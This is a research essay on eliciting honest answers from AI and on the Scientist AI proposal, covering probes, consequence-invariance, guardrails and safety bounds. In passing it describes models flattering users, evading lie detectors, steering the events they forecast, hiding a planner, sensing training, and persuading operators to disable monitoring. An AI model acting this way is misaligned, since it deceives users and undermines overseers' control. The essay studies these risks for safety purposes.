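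Another idea is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge a user's answers to simple sums. Each prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed towards agreeing with the user. At deployment they used a label of 0%, which the model had never seen in training. With this label, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels.

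The average combines six runs that worked with three that did not. The test was also easier than the case in the theorem. Rejecting a wrong answer always scored 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 depending on the label, so for half of the label range training already favoured the truth. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not take a hypothetical perfect evaluator seriously and might keep answering for the evaluators it has encountered. They present the method as motivated by ELK, but not as a reply to the impossibility theorem, and as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published such a reply.

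### Feedback on internal states

The theorems cover rewards that depend on what the agent does. Two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently, so Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. There is some evidence that the relevant knowledge is available in the model's activations. In one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) before reinforcement learning, and the probe could still recover the truth after honesty had collapsed.

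Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the reward. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B, an open language model, and estimated whether a claim was made up and whether a correction had fixed it. The trained model could change the frozen copy's activations only by writing different text. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims, and the other 48 came from the model retracting or correcting claims that the monitoring probes flagged.

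Those probes learned from labels produced by another language model with access to web search. If that model makes systematic mistakes, the probes may learn them too, and the first theorem becomes relevant again. More generally, the problem remains when an evaluator consults a probe that is right throughout training but wrong elsewhere, because an agent that satisfies the probe can get as much reward in training as an honest one. Probes help to the extent that they are right in cases where a human would be wrong.

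Training against a probe can also make the probe less useful. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that adding a lie detector to the labelling process sometimes produced honest models and sometimes produced models that evaded the detector. The result depended on the detector's accuracy, how much the model explored during training, and how strongly training kept it close to an honest starting point.

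Developers can avoid this pressure by using internal evidence only to monitor the model, not to train it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a related aim of distinguishing predictions that the diamond will actually stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to stay. A monitor could do this by flagging predictions that the model produces in an unusual way, without translating all of the model's knowledge into human terms.

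### Shared variables

The formal framework assumes that the agent's subjective model has the same variables as the objective one, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Christiano and colleagues considered the failure of this assumption a central difficulty and called the resulting problem ontology identification. In their example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the AI's model records what occupies each point in space. An honest reporter can still answer by finding the diamond's coordinates and checking which description fits. Less familiar concepts may have no such translation, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

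The assumption that the AI shares all of the developers' concepts makes their task easier, so dropping it is unlikely to help them escape the impossibility result. The positive result depends more on the assumption, because the proof that capable agents are truthful whenever they are honest compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same variable. To get honest answers from an AI with unfamiliar concepts, researchers would first have to match its variables to human ones, which brings back the identifiability problem from the section on recovering causal variables.

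## How the Scientist AI is meant to work

The Scientist AI is a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his institute LawZero. To get honest answers, developers would train a system to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data, instead of training it on evaluators' approval. They would treat what people have written as evidence about the world, not as text to imitate. Bengio also co-authored the 2021 review of causal representation learning by Schölkopf and colleagues, and several ideas from that research reappear in the design.

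### The 2025 proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described the first version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that an AI system is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. Their system would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

It had two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Each theory is a causal model, written in ordinary or formal language. Its weight depends on how well it predicts the data and on how short it is:

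$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times 2^{-L}$$

Here $L$ is the theory's length in bits. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival has to make the data 1,024 times more probable to get the same weight. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions according to these weights. If two theories have equal weight, and one predicts that an action will certainly cause harm while the other predicts no harm, the average is a 50% chance of harm. Ordinary training might produce a model that uses either theory alone.

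Bengio and colleagues used the board game Go to explain why the two parts should be separate. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can learn from any number of games generated from the rules. If the world is similar, a modest amount of real data could identify good theories, and simulations from those theories could then train the inference machine. They acknowledged that this approach has worked best where the rules were known in advance, and less well where a system had to learn them. The search for theories is also not guaranteed to find the best one. They compared it to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and suggested giving the system all existing human theories as starting points.

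In the short term, the plan was to fine-tune an existing model to estimate the risks of other systems' actions. The full Scientist AI would come later and be trained from scratch.

The 2025 paper also warned that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. A year later, Bengio described a controlled version of this as the next stage of the research. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he said that his presentations had focused heavily on the absence of agency and that he could have explained the idea better. With an honest predictor, one can ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. Bengio said he was working on an agent of this kind, with modified training and the same sort of guarantees. The formal paper that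 followed in July covers only the predictor and leaves the design of an agent to future work.

### Rewriting the data

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the world model and inference machine with a Predictor and an Explainer. Causal theories remain in the mathematics as hypotheses, but no component has to write out a complete one. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, still gives a full causal world model as the eventual aim.

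The formal version distinguishes definitions from requirements, which a builder has to satisfy, and from assumptions, which the paper supports only with informal arguments. One of its examples is the claim "compound C has property P". Here, P stands for lowering blood pressure.

In the first stage, called contextualization, software turns raw text into statements that are definitely true or false. The definition allows two kinds of record:

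- A **factual observation** is a measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A reading from a blood-pressure monitor could qualify.
- A **communication act** records that a named source said something, with the date and place of publication. For example, "The manufacturer's press release of 3 March 2025 stated: compound C lowers blood pressure."

The second record is true even if the drug does nothing. The Predictor must be trained only on records of these two kinds, so the manufacturer's claim never enters the data as an established fact. People can still ask the Predictor how probable the claim is by writing the claim in the form reserved for facts.

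Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim. The Predictor, trained on attributed data, would mainly learn from the extra copies about the people who write such things.

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The boundary between the two kinds of record is also harder to draw than the definition suggests. One of their examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is neither a single measurement nor a theorem, so someone has to decide when a well-supported conclusion counts as verified.

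If the software records a true statement as somebody's claim, the Predictor only loses some evidence. But if it records a false statement as a fact, Bayesian updating gives that statement a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. The paper's rule is therefore to attribute a statement to its source unless there is a clear reason not to.

### A posterior over causal hypotheses

The Predictor, $Q$, receives a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

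$$Q(y \mid x) \;\approx\; P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The paper requires a training objective that equals zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query, but does not specify one. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

The hypotheses are structural causal models whose variables are statements. There are infinitely many statements, so each model is a program that produces the equation for any statement on request. Each model is also itself a variable, equal to 1 if all its equations hold, so it can have a posterior probability.

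To see why the causal structure matters, suppose that three websites report that compound C lowers blood pressure, and that the prior probability that it does is 20%, or odds of 0.25. In one causal model, each report comes from a different laboratory that tested the compound separately. Each laboratory would report success 80% of the time if the compound works and 20% of the time if it does not, so each report multiplies the odds by 4. Three reports raise the odds to 16, or a probability of 94%.

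In another model, all three websites copied the manufacturer's press release. The manufacturer would issue the release 90% of the time if the drug works and 60% if it does not. The odds that the drug works rise only to 0.375, or a probability of 27%, and more copies would not change this. If the two causal models are equally probable given all the data, the Predictor should answer with the average, about 61%. The dates and sources that contextualization preserves would help to show which model is right.

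The methods in earlier sections need the data to identify a single causal graph. A Bayesian posterior can instead spread probability across the graphs that fit the data. If the records cannot show whether storks bring babies, the posterior gives some weight to both possibilities. This avoids false confidence but does not supply the missing causal knowledge, and in such cases the answer depends heavily on the prior.

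The posterior is supposed to be informative if two requirements are met. First, the candidate models must include a correct one, which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible because the candidates can use any mathematics or computer code. Second, the data must eventually reveal everything about the causal model that observable statements could reveal, which is a strong demand on data that nobody collected for this purpose. Even then, some ambiguities would remain. For example, the framework cannot establish whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse.

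In this paper, a Predictor is "honest" if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects those answers would have. In the previous section, an honest answer was instead the system's own best guess. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the prior may be poor or the data misleading.

Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, becomes rare as training continues. Such an answer is off by more than five percentage points, so it becomes rare once nearly all errors are smaller than that. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive in use. Showing that a real network would do so is the difficult part, and the paper offers no evidence on it.

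### Hidden facts as explanations

The data may contain hundreds of claims about compound C but no record that states as a fact that the drug works. The Predictor has to infer whether it works from the effects this would have on the records, as a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms.

This is the purpose of the Explainer, a generative model that proposes hidden statements relevant to a query. To account for the press release, it might propose that the company's trial had no control group, or that the company needed to raise money. Whenever a record contains a claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true, so "Compound C lowers blood pressure" is always among the possible causes of the press release. The Explainer only selects the statements, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities.

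If $r$ is a record and $z$ stands for the truth values of the hidden statements, the probability of the record is

$$Q(r \mid x) = \sum_{z} Q(z \mid x)\, Q(r \mid x, z)$$

Training on the record can therefore change $Q(z \mid x)$, the probabilities of the hidden statements, even though nobody has observed those statements. Training a model only to predict the next word of a text involves no separate variable for whether the text is true.

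The same calculation can improve an answer at run time. Suppose someone asks whether the next independent laboratory will report that compound C works. The Predictor gives the drug a 61% chance of working, and laboratories report success 80% of the time for drugs that work and 20% for those that do not. The answer should be 0.61 × 0.8 + 0.39 × 0.2, or about 57%. An immediate answer of 75% would be inconsistent with the Predictor's other probabilities. In practice there are too many hidden statements to sum over, so the system would sample a few sets of them from the Explainer and average the results. It could also show the sampled statements to the user as an explanation.

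All this helps only if facts about the world explain much of the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will usually give such facts a central role. They argue that one fact can account for many reports at once, whereas a model without it needs a separate explanation for each report.

Suppose 20 laboratories each test two compounds, C and D. Sixteen report that C works, and four report that D works. If each report is an independent coin toss, the probability of this pattern is $(1/2)^{40}$. If instead each compound either works or does not, with equal chances, and each laboratory is right 80% of the time, the pattern is about 560 times more probable. Under the length prior from 2025, that would offset the penalty for about nine extra bits of theory. With thousands of compounds, the advantage would be enormous.

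But the laboratories might agree because they all follow expert opinion, so the hidden variable "experts believe that C works" could explain their reports as well as "C works" does. Bengio and colleagues reply that beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that a fact also has to fit measurements, deductions and statements in many languages. For compound C, measurements from patients would distinguish the drug's effect from experts' opinion of it. In fields with few measurements, the distinction is much harder to learn.

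The difficulty is related to identifiability. The Scientist AI doesn't have to discover its variables in pixels, because each variable already has a sentence as its name. However, the Predictor may still not use that sentence with its ordinary meaning. A second assumption is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently exclude the intended meaning unless the data justify it. This is a reasonable hypothesis because existing models are skilled with language and the same words recur in many contexts, but its conditions are far less precise than those of the theorems on recovering hidden variables.

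### Predictions that affect what they predict

Whether compound C lowers blood pressure does not depend on what the Predictor reports. Whether C becomes the most prescribed drug next year might, because doctors could read the forecast and act on it. A requirement therefore treats each released prediction as an intervention. If $\tilde{Q}(y \mid x)$ is the answer that people receive, the Predictor must be able to estimate

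$$Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

for different values of $q$. As with the barometer, setting the forecast to a high value by hand provides no evidence about the drug, but here it can still change what doctors prescribe.

By definition, a released answer is consistent if it remains the Predictor's estimate after its own effect is taken into account:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

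Suppose the chance that C becomes the most prescribed drug is $0.2 + 0.5q$ when the published forecast is $q$. The only consistent forecast is then 40%. Other cases can have more than one. If hospitals hoard a drug when they expect a shortage, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of shortage might both be consistent. Separate code with explicit rules chooses between them, and the choice never feeds back into the Predictor's training. This separation is part of consequence-invariance, which the next section examines.

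The treatment of interventions is still incomplete. The formal language in Bengio and colleagues' paper does not include statements with $\mathrm{do}$, although they sketch how to add them. They suggest training on such statements and on small artificial cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurately evaluating these hypothetical questions as an open problem.

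Another requirement is that every future variable must have the same causal mechanism as some past variable. For instance, compound C must act on next year's patients through the same mechanism as it did on last year's. This applies the idea of stable mechanisms from the first section across time, and it allows old data to constrain predictions about new circumstances.

The paper calls this a requirement, but it is also an assumption about the world. It is very plausible for chemistry. Doctors' prescribing habits, however, can change when a new law or a rival drug appears, so a fixed mechanism would need to include both as inputs. If those inputs never varied in the past, the data provide little evidence about their effects. Several explanations would then fit, as with the two possible goals in CoinRun, and a good approximation of the posterior would reflect that uncertainty instead of concentrating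 on one explanation.

In the last stage, the scaffold, which is code outside the Predictor, controls what the system releases. It could return the 61% estimate for compound C, along with the hidden statements behind it. If someone asked how to turn the compound into a poison, the scaffold could withhold the answer after a guardrail check. The scaffold can also call other tools, including an agent that is not fully trusted, so the complete system may act as an agent even if the Predictor does not.

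### What researchers have built

The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. The earliest implemented work behind the design is research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio helped develop. A GFlowNet is a generative model trained to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. For causal discovery, the objects are graphs and the score is the prior times the likelihood, so the trained network samples from the posterior over graphs.

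A case with two variables shows how this sampling differs from ordinary optimization. Suppose the scores are 1 for no arrow, 3 for $X \to Y$ and 3 for $Y \to X$. The total is 7, so the sampler should leave the graph empty one time in seven and draw each arrow three times in seven. An optimizer would return one of the two arrows every time, without showing that the other fits equally well.

Listing all the graphs soon becomes impossible. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten variables allow more than $4 \times 10^{18}$. A GFlowNet tries only a small share of them and has to generalize to the rest, so it can miss a good graph that is unlike any it has tried.

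Tristan Deleu and others applied GFlowNets to causal graphs in 2022 and 2023. According to Bengio and colleagues, this work showed that GFlowNets can generate descriptions of causal models, sampling them approximately from the posterior. They added that researchers had tried the method only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a leading language model to generate. In these problems the researcher supplies a fixed list of variables, whereas the Scientist AI would need to handle any statement people can write, and most of the relevant statements would be unobserved. The 2026 paper still cites Deleu's 2022 work as an early implementation.

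Work by Edward Hu and others is closer to the Explainer. They fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective, treating the chain of reasoning that leads to an answer as a hidden variable and training the model to sample probable chains. The Explainer would also have to divide the reasoning into separate statements that the Predictor can evaluate individually.

LawZero's research page lists three works: the 2025 proposal, the non-technical overview, and an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's activations while it processed one sentence, either by masking some of them or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the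 prompt to tell masking from noise.

Developers have used this kind of masking during training, so the result raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. That matters for AI safety in general, but the experiment did not test a Predictor, an Explainer or contextualized data. The page omits the July paper, so it is an incomplete record of the institute's work. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales, but they give no results.

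Outside researchers can test one part of the specification on existing models. A trained Predictor's direct answer should agree with the average it gets by reasoning through hidden statements, the two figures compared in the example of 75% against 57%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checks for this agreement in leading language models that have had no such training, using hidden variables that the model has to infer from evidence in the prompt. Earlier studies cited there found that language models violate even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

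A system can be consistently wrong, so agreement alone would not show that its answers are accurate. Bengio and colleagues propose further tests of whether a Predictor separates facts from claims. A researcher could ask for the probability that compound C lowers blood pressure and, separately, the probability that the manufacturer would say so. The two answers should differ when the manufacturer has a record of false claims, and each should stay the same when the researcher rephrases or translates the question. The July paper leaves such tests, and the empirical validation of contextualization, to future work.

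## The safety argument for the Scientist AI and its critics

A forecaster whose forecasts influence events can become more accurate by learning how the world works or by pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Training that rewards accuracy after deployment rewards both. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariance, which means that training must never favour a Predictor for the effects its deployed answers would have.

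Informally, the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Developers must not reward answers for pleasing users, or choose a version because its forecasts proved most accurate after release. They can still train the Predictor to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, training can penalize it for misjudging the chance of a blackout, but not for causing one.

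### A symmetry between futures

The formal version compares futures that were equally likely beforehand. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every toss of a fair coin next year. Write $\sigma Q$ for the Predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers its relabelled version. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

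$$T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

where $T(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that a training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$. The objective must also give $Q$ and $\sigma Q$ the same score. An objective that gave a Predictor extra credit because its answers made heads more likely would deny that credit to its mirror image, whose answers make tails more likely, so it would break the rule.

The Bayesian posterior is unchanged by $\sigma$, because relabelling the future changes neither the data nor the prior. An untrained network will almost certainly lack this symmetry, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every Predictor produced during training.

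Consequence-invariance differs from the invariance across environments discussed in earlier sections. Invariant risk minimization looks for relations between features and labels that hold in several datasets, and developers can test those relations on new data. Consequence-invariance instead restricts how training treats equally likely futures. A Predictor trained this way could still identify cows by the grass under them, and developers could still choose a classifier for its effect on users even if it uses only stable features.

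Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a random walk. A point on a line moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences the move. If the Predictor forecasts a 70% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 70%. Any forecast between 25% and 75%, the limits of this influence, becomes correct once people have seen it.

A Predictor could use this to drive the point to position 10. It would forecast 75% when the point is left of 10 and 25% when it is right of 10. Each forecast would be perfectly calibrated. If developers scored forecasts on what happened next, this Predictor would beat one that always forecast 50%, with an expected squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 against 0.25.

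The relevant symmetry here swaps left and right. Let $b(z)$ be the forecast probability of a step to the right from position $z$, minus one half. For a consequence-invariant Predictor,

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

Steering the point to 10 requires $b(5) = b(-5) = 0.25$, but the symmetry would make $b(-5) = -0.25$. A consequence-invariant Predictor therefore cannot steer the point to 10 from everywhere on the line.

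The Predictor can steer the point to zero. Pushing right from every negative position and left from every positive one satisfies the equation, because zero is its own mirror image. This strategy would keep the point within two steps of zero about 93% of the time in the long run. With neutral forecasts, the point would be about eight steps from its start, on average, after 100 steps.

The example also depends on a uniform prior over the forecasts that the system might publish. In a variant where the walk runs around a ring from a random starting point, all positions are interchangeable, and the symmetry rules out every target. In general, the protection depends on how many relabellings turn an outcome into a distinct alternative that someone could express as a query. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Many serious harms are more like the target at zero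 than a position on the ring. Loss of control of an AI system, for example, has no obvious alternative of equal probability to swap it with. The symmetry is therefore weak protection on its own, and in the safety argument it only supports a premise about training.

### The guardrail

The Predictor does not decide which of its answers to release. Developers first describe a harmful event $H$ in ordinary language, for example that the system has persuaded its operators to switch off monitoring. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely $H$ is if it releases the answer and how likely $H$ is if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer if

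$$\mathrm{logit}\, Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\text{release})) - \mathrm{logit}\, Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\text{withhold})) \ \ge\ \alpha$$

Here $c$ is the context, $\alpha$ is a threshold that the developers choose, and $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds.

If releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The same threshold would allow an answer that raised the risk from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.41. The rule therefore allows a larger percentage-point increase in risk when harm is already likely than when it is rare.

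It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. That is reasonable for a question about making poison but not for a storm warning, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases like the latter need a separate analysis. Small permitted risks can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of $H$ by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the probability could rise from one in a million to about 2%. The paper therefore sets another limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the added risk from the whole deployment, and assumes that the true posterior would stay within this limit if it were deployed behind the same guardrail.

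### The bound

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. Training might stop at such a Predictor before it reaches the posterior. To bound the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same training loss, and define two quantities:

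- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are still random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the share in a band.

At every step of training, they prove,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \ \le\ C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof starts within each band, where the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most the product on the right. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed that product either.

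With invented values of 1,000 for $C_{\text{bad}}$ and one in a billion for $R_{\text{shell}}$, the bound is one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion instead, the bound would be 1 and guarantee nothing. Nobody has measured either factor for a real system, and the paper concedes that neither can be computed directly in practice.

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is particularly hard to estimate because of how it is defined. The bands that matter most are those where a well-trained Predictor would end up, and the relevant share is measured among random networks that predict equally well. Random initialization almost never produces such a network, so developers cannot estimate the share by generating a sample and counting.

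The paper also offers a weaker result that does not rely on the premise about $C_{\text{bad}}$. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. But this does not show that the system is safe when training stops before that limit, as all real training does.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$.

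The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the misjudgments are independent, which Bengio and colleagues use only for illustration and not in the theorem. A network's mistakes often have a common cause. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had learned to treat warm, supportive replies as harmless, that single error could produce all 10,000 misjudgments, and the share would be 1%.

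An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument that treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each query. Suppose there are a million dimensions, 100 of them critical, and harm requires at least 1% of the total squared error to fall on those 100. If all directions are equally likely, the critical queries receive 0.01% of the error on average, and the appendix's formula puts the chance of their receiving 1% or more below $10^{-7{,}800}$. But neural networks are not equally likely to err in all directions. The paper acknowledges that harmful errors can be much less rare if they lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely with little change in loss.

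The objective is supposed to prevent this by giving some weight to questions about safety, but that weight may be too small. If safety questions make up 1% of the training weight, and a Predictor is badly wrong on one in 10,000 of them, those errors account for only a millionth of the total weight.

Another, older argument is that goal-directed systems should become more common as predictions improve. The LessWrong discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes the claim that the best model of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. A commenter objected that this assumes an agent trapped in a box, whereas developers build predictors by fitting models to past observations and extrapolating.

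The commenter is right about how people train predictors, but the training method does not determine what kind of computation fits the data best. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden planner would either appear in the Predictor's explanations or have to make coordinated errors, which would increase its loss. This is plausible if the errors cover many training questions, but less convincing if the planner answers honestly except in a few rare situations.

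### Does training favour them?

Even if dangerous Predictors are rare at first, training might select for them. A random player almost never wins at Go, yet training on wins produces strong players. Consequence-invariance removes this kind of signal. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something the optimizer responds to, such as the size of the gradients.

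The CoinRun agents, which learned an unintended goal, fit this account well because their training rewarded them for the effects of their actions, which consequence-invariance forbids. Emergent misalignment fits less well because it can arise from fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, with no reward for the effects of the model's answers. Consequence-invariance alone would not have prevented it, so the Scientist AI would depend on its rewritten data. If the dataset records only that a named source gave harmful medical advice, the Predictor has to explain the source's behaviour and has no direct reason to copy it.

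$C_{\text{bad}}$ could also be surprisingly large. According to the appendix, training can multiply the dangerous share by at most $e^{K}$, where $K$ measures how well the features visible to the optimizer identify dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect $K$ to grow roughly in proportion to the number of critical errors that harm requires. If $K$ were 100 in the example with a million queries, training could multiply the share by about $10^{43}$. That would barely matter if the initial share were $10^{-7{,}800}$, but it could turn an initial share of one in a billion into a majority. The argument therefore depends on dangerous Predictors being astronomically rare before training, and the estimates of that rarity assume that errors have no common cause.

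### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In the random walk, every forecast from 25% to 75% would be accurate if published, so accuracy cannot always determine which forecast to publish. Whoever chooses the forecast also chooses which way the point tends to move.

In LawZero's design, the scaffold makes this choice using explicit rules that people can audit. It might choose the consistent forecast with the lowest predicted chance of $H$. If no forecast is consistent, it can publish the one closest to being consistent.

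Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a system which reasons as if its answers had no effect will be wrong about the world it is in. The new version addresses this objection by treating publication as an intervention, so it does model the effects of its answers. However, the scaffold now makes decisions that can shape events, and the theorem does not show that the scaffold's rules are good.

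Critics also worry about repeated training. A Predictor's answers change the world, and records of those changes may enter its successor's dataset, so one Predictor could influence the next. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the current training run rewards such influence, because its dataset is fixed. That is a good answer for a single run, but over several generations developers may keep only the designs that did well in deployment. This would also select Predictors for their consequences, so the paper forbids it, but a company with customers would find the rule hard to follow.

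### Old mechanisms in new situations

If developers cannot train the Predictor on the consequences of deployment, it has to infer them from what it learned about the past. The paper sketches an objective with two parts. The first fits explanations to existing data. The second uses those explanations to train predictions about the future, but errors in these predictions cannot change the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this objective satisfies the formal symmetry.

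The construction requires future events to share their mechanisms with past ones, as described in the previous section. But no society has yet relied on a highly capable Predictor, and people might defer to it in ways they never deferred to a weather service. The paper relies on the system being cautious in such cases, because the posterior should give some probability to harmful possibilities and the guardrail should then block more answers.

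Caution of this kind helps only if the posterior gives the harmful possibility enough weight. The theorem cannot be used to check this, because the posterior is both the training target and the standard for deciding which Predictors are dangerous. If the posterior gives a hazard too little weight, a Predictor that does the same still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues describe whether the posterior gives enough weight to harm as a separate question that their theorems do not settle. That question is central to distribution shift, because the paper treats generalization to deployment as the task of approximating a posterior and leaves open whether that posterior is right about deployment.

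### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states that its results also cover non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. A month later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that their design only partly solves the ELK problem, but that their safety guarantees do not need a full solution. Their paper does not discuss the earlier theorem, though Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

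The theorem applies to a training strategy that is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training. On paper, the Scientist AI's strategy is not indifferent, because its objective must reach zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query, including queries about facts nobody has observed. Suppose the posterior gives compound C, the drug from the previous section, a 27% chance of lowering blood pressure, while most people who write about the drug are sure it works. A Predictor that simulated those people would answer close to 100%. The objective would penalize that answer, so the theorem's premise would not hold.

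But no record in the data states whether the drug works, and developers cannot calculate the posterior to check the answer. A practical objective has to score the answer indirectly, by how well the hidden statements explain the records. The Predictor could treat "compound C lowers blood pressure" as a claim that experts believe it does. If the objective scored that reading and the literal one equally, training would not favor either, and the theorem would apply again.

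The dispute depends on whether developers can build an objective whose only optimum is the honest posterior, with each statement keeping its ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues require the optimum to be unique and give informal arguments that statements will keep their ordinary meaning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that questions refer unambiguously to shared variables, so its framework does not show whether those arguments succeed.

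In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that safety does not require full honesty. He imagined a Predictor that classifies statements as true, false or unknown after training on statements whose truth is certain. With enough data and computing power, he said, it might answer "unknown" when it had enough information to classify a statement, but it would not confidently give a wrong answer. The guardrail could then treat "unknown" as unsafe. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he would ask whether its posterior probability lies within some range, such as 90% to 95%, which is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

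This works best for claims that follow from proofs or computations. The imaginary vault in the original ELK report is a harder case. A person looking at faked camera footage would confidently say that the diamond is still there, and a Predictor that had learned to simulate people would confidently give the same false answer. Bengio's argument is supposed to rule out this kind of failure.

When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the hidden statements would drift. He could not completely rule this out, and suggested checking their meaning against an ordinary language model. This would catch large changes. But such models learn from what people write, so agreement with one cannot show that a statement means "this is true" rather than "people would say this".

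The simulator also weakens the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. One simple tendency makes it underestimate harm wherever people would, so its errors are coordinated without any goal or plan. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic failure of meaning that lined up with $H$ would make a Predictor dangerous. They expect this to be rare, because a false meaning would have to fit all the related evidence. But where measurements are lacking, a consistent set of mistaken human beliefs could fit the evidence that is available.

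### Usefulness, cost and agents

Other critics doubt that a system which never acts could be a good scientist. Observational data often cannot distinguish between causal graphs, as in the example of storks and births, and researchers usually run experiments to find out which is right. The design does allow experiments. The data can include the results of experiments that people have already run, and the scaffold can use searches, databases and other tools. The Predictor can use the results in its current answer, but they must not be used to train it to steer the world through its choice of tools. This meets the objection in principle, though a rival system that learns directly from its own experiments might still progress faster.

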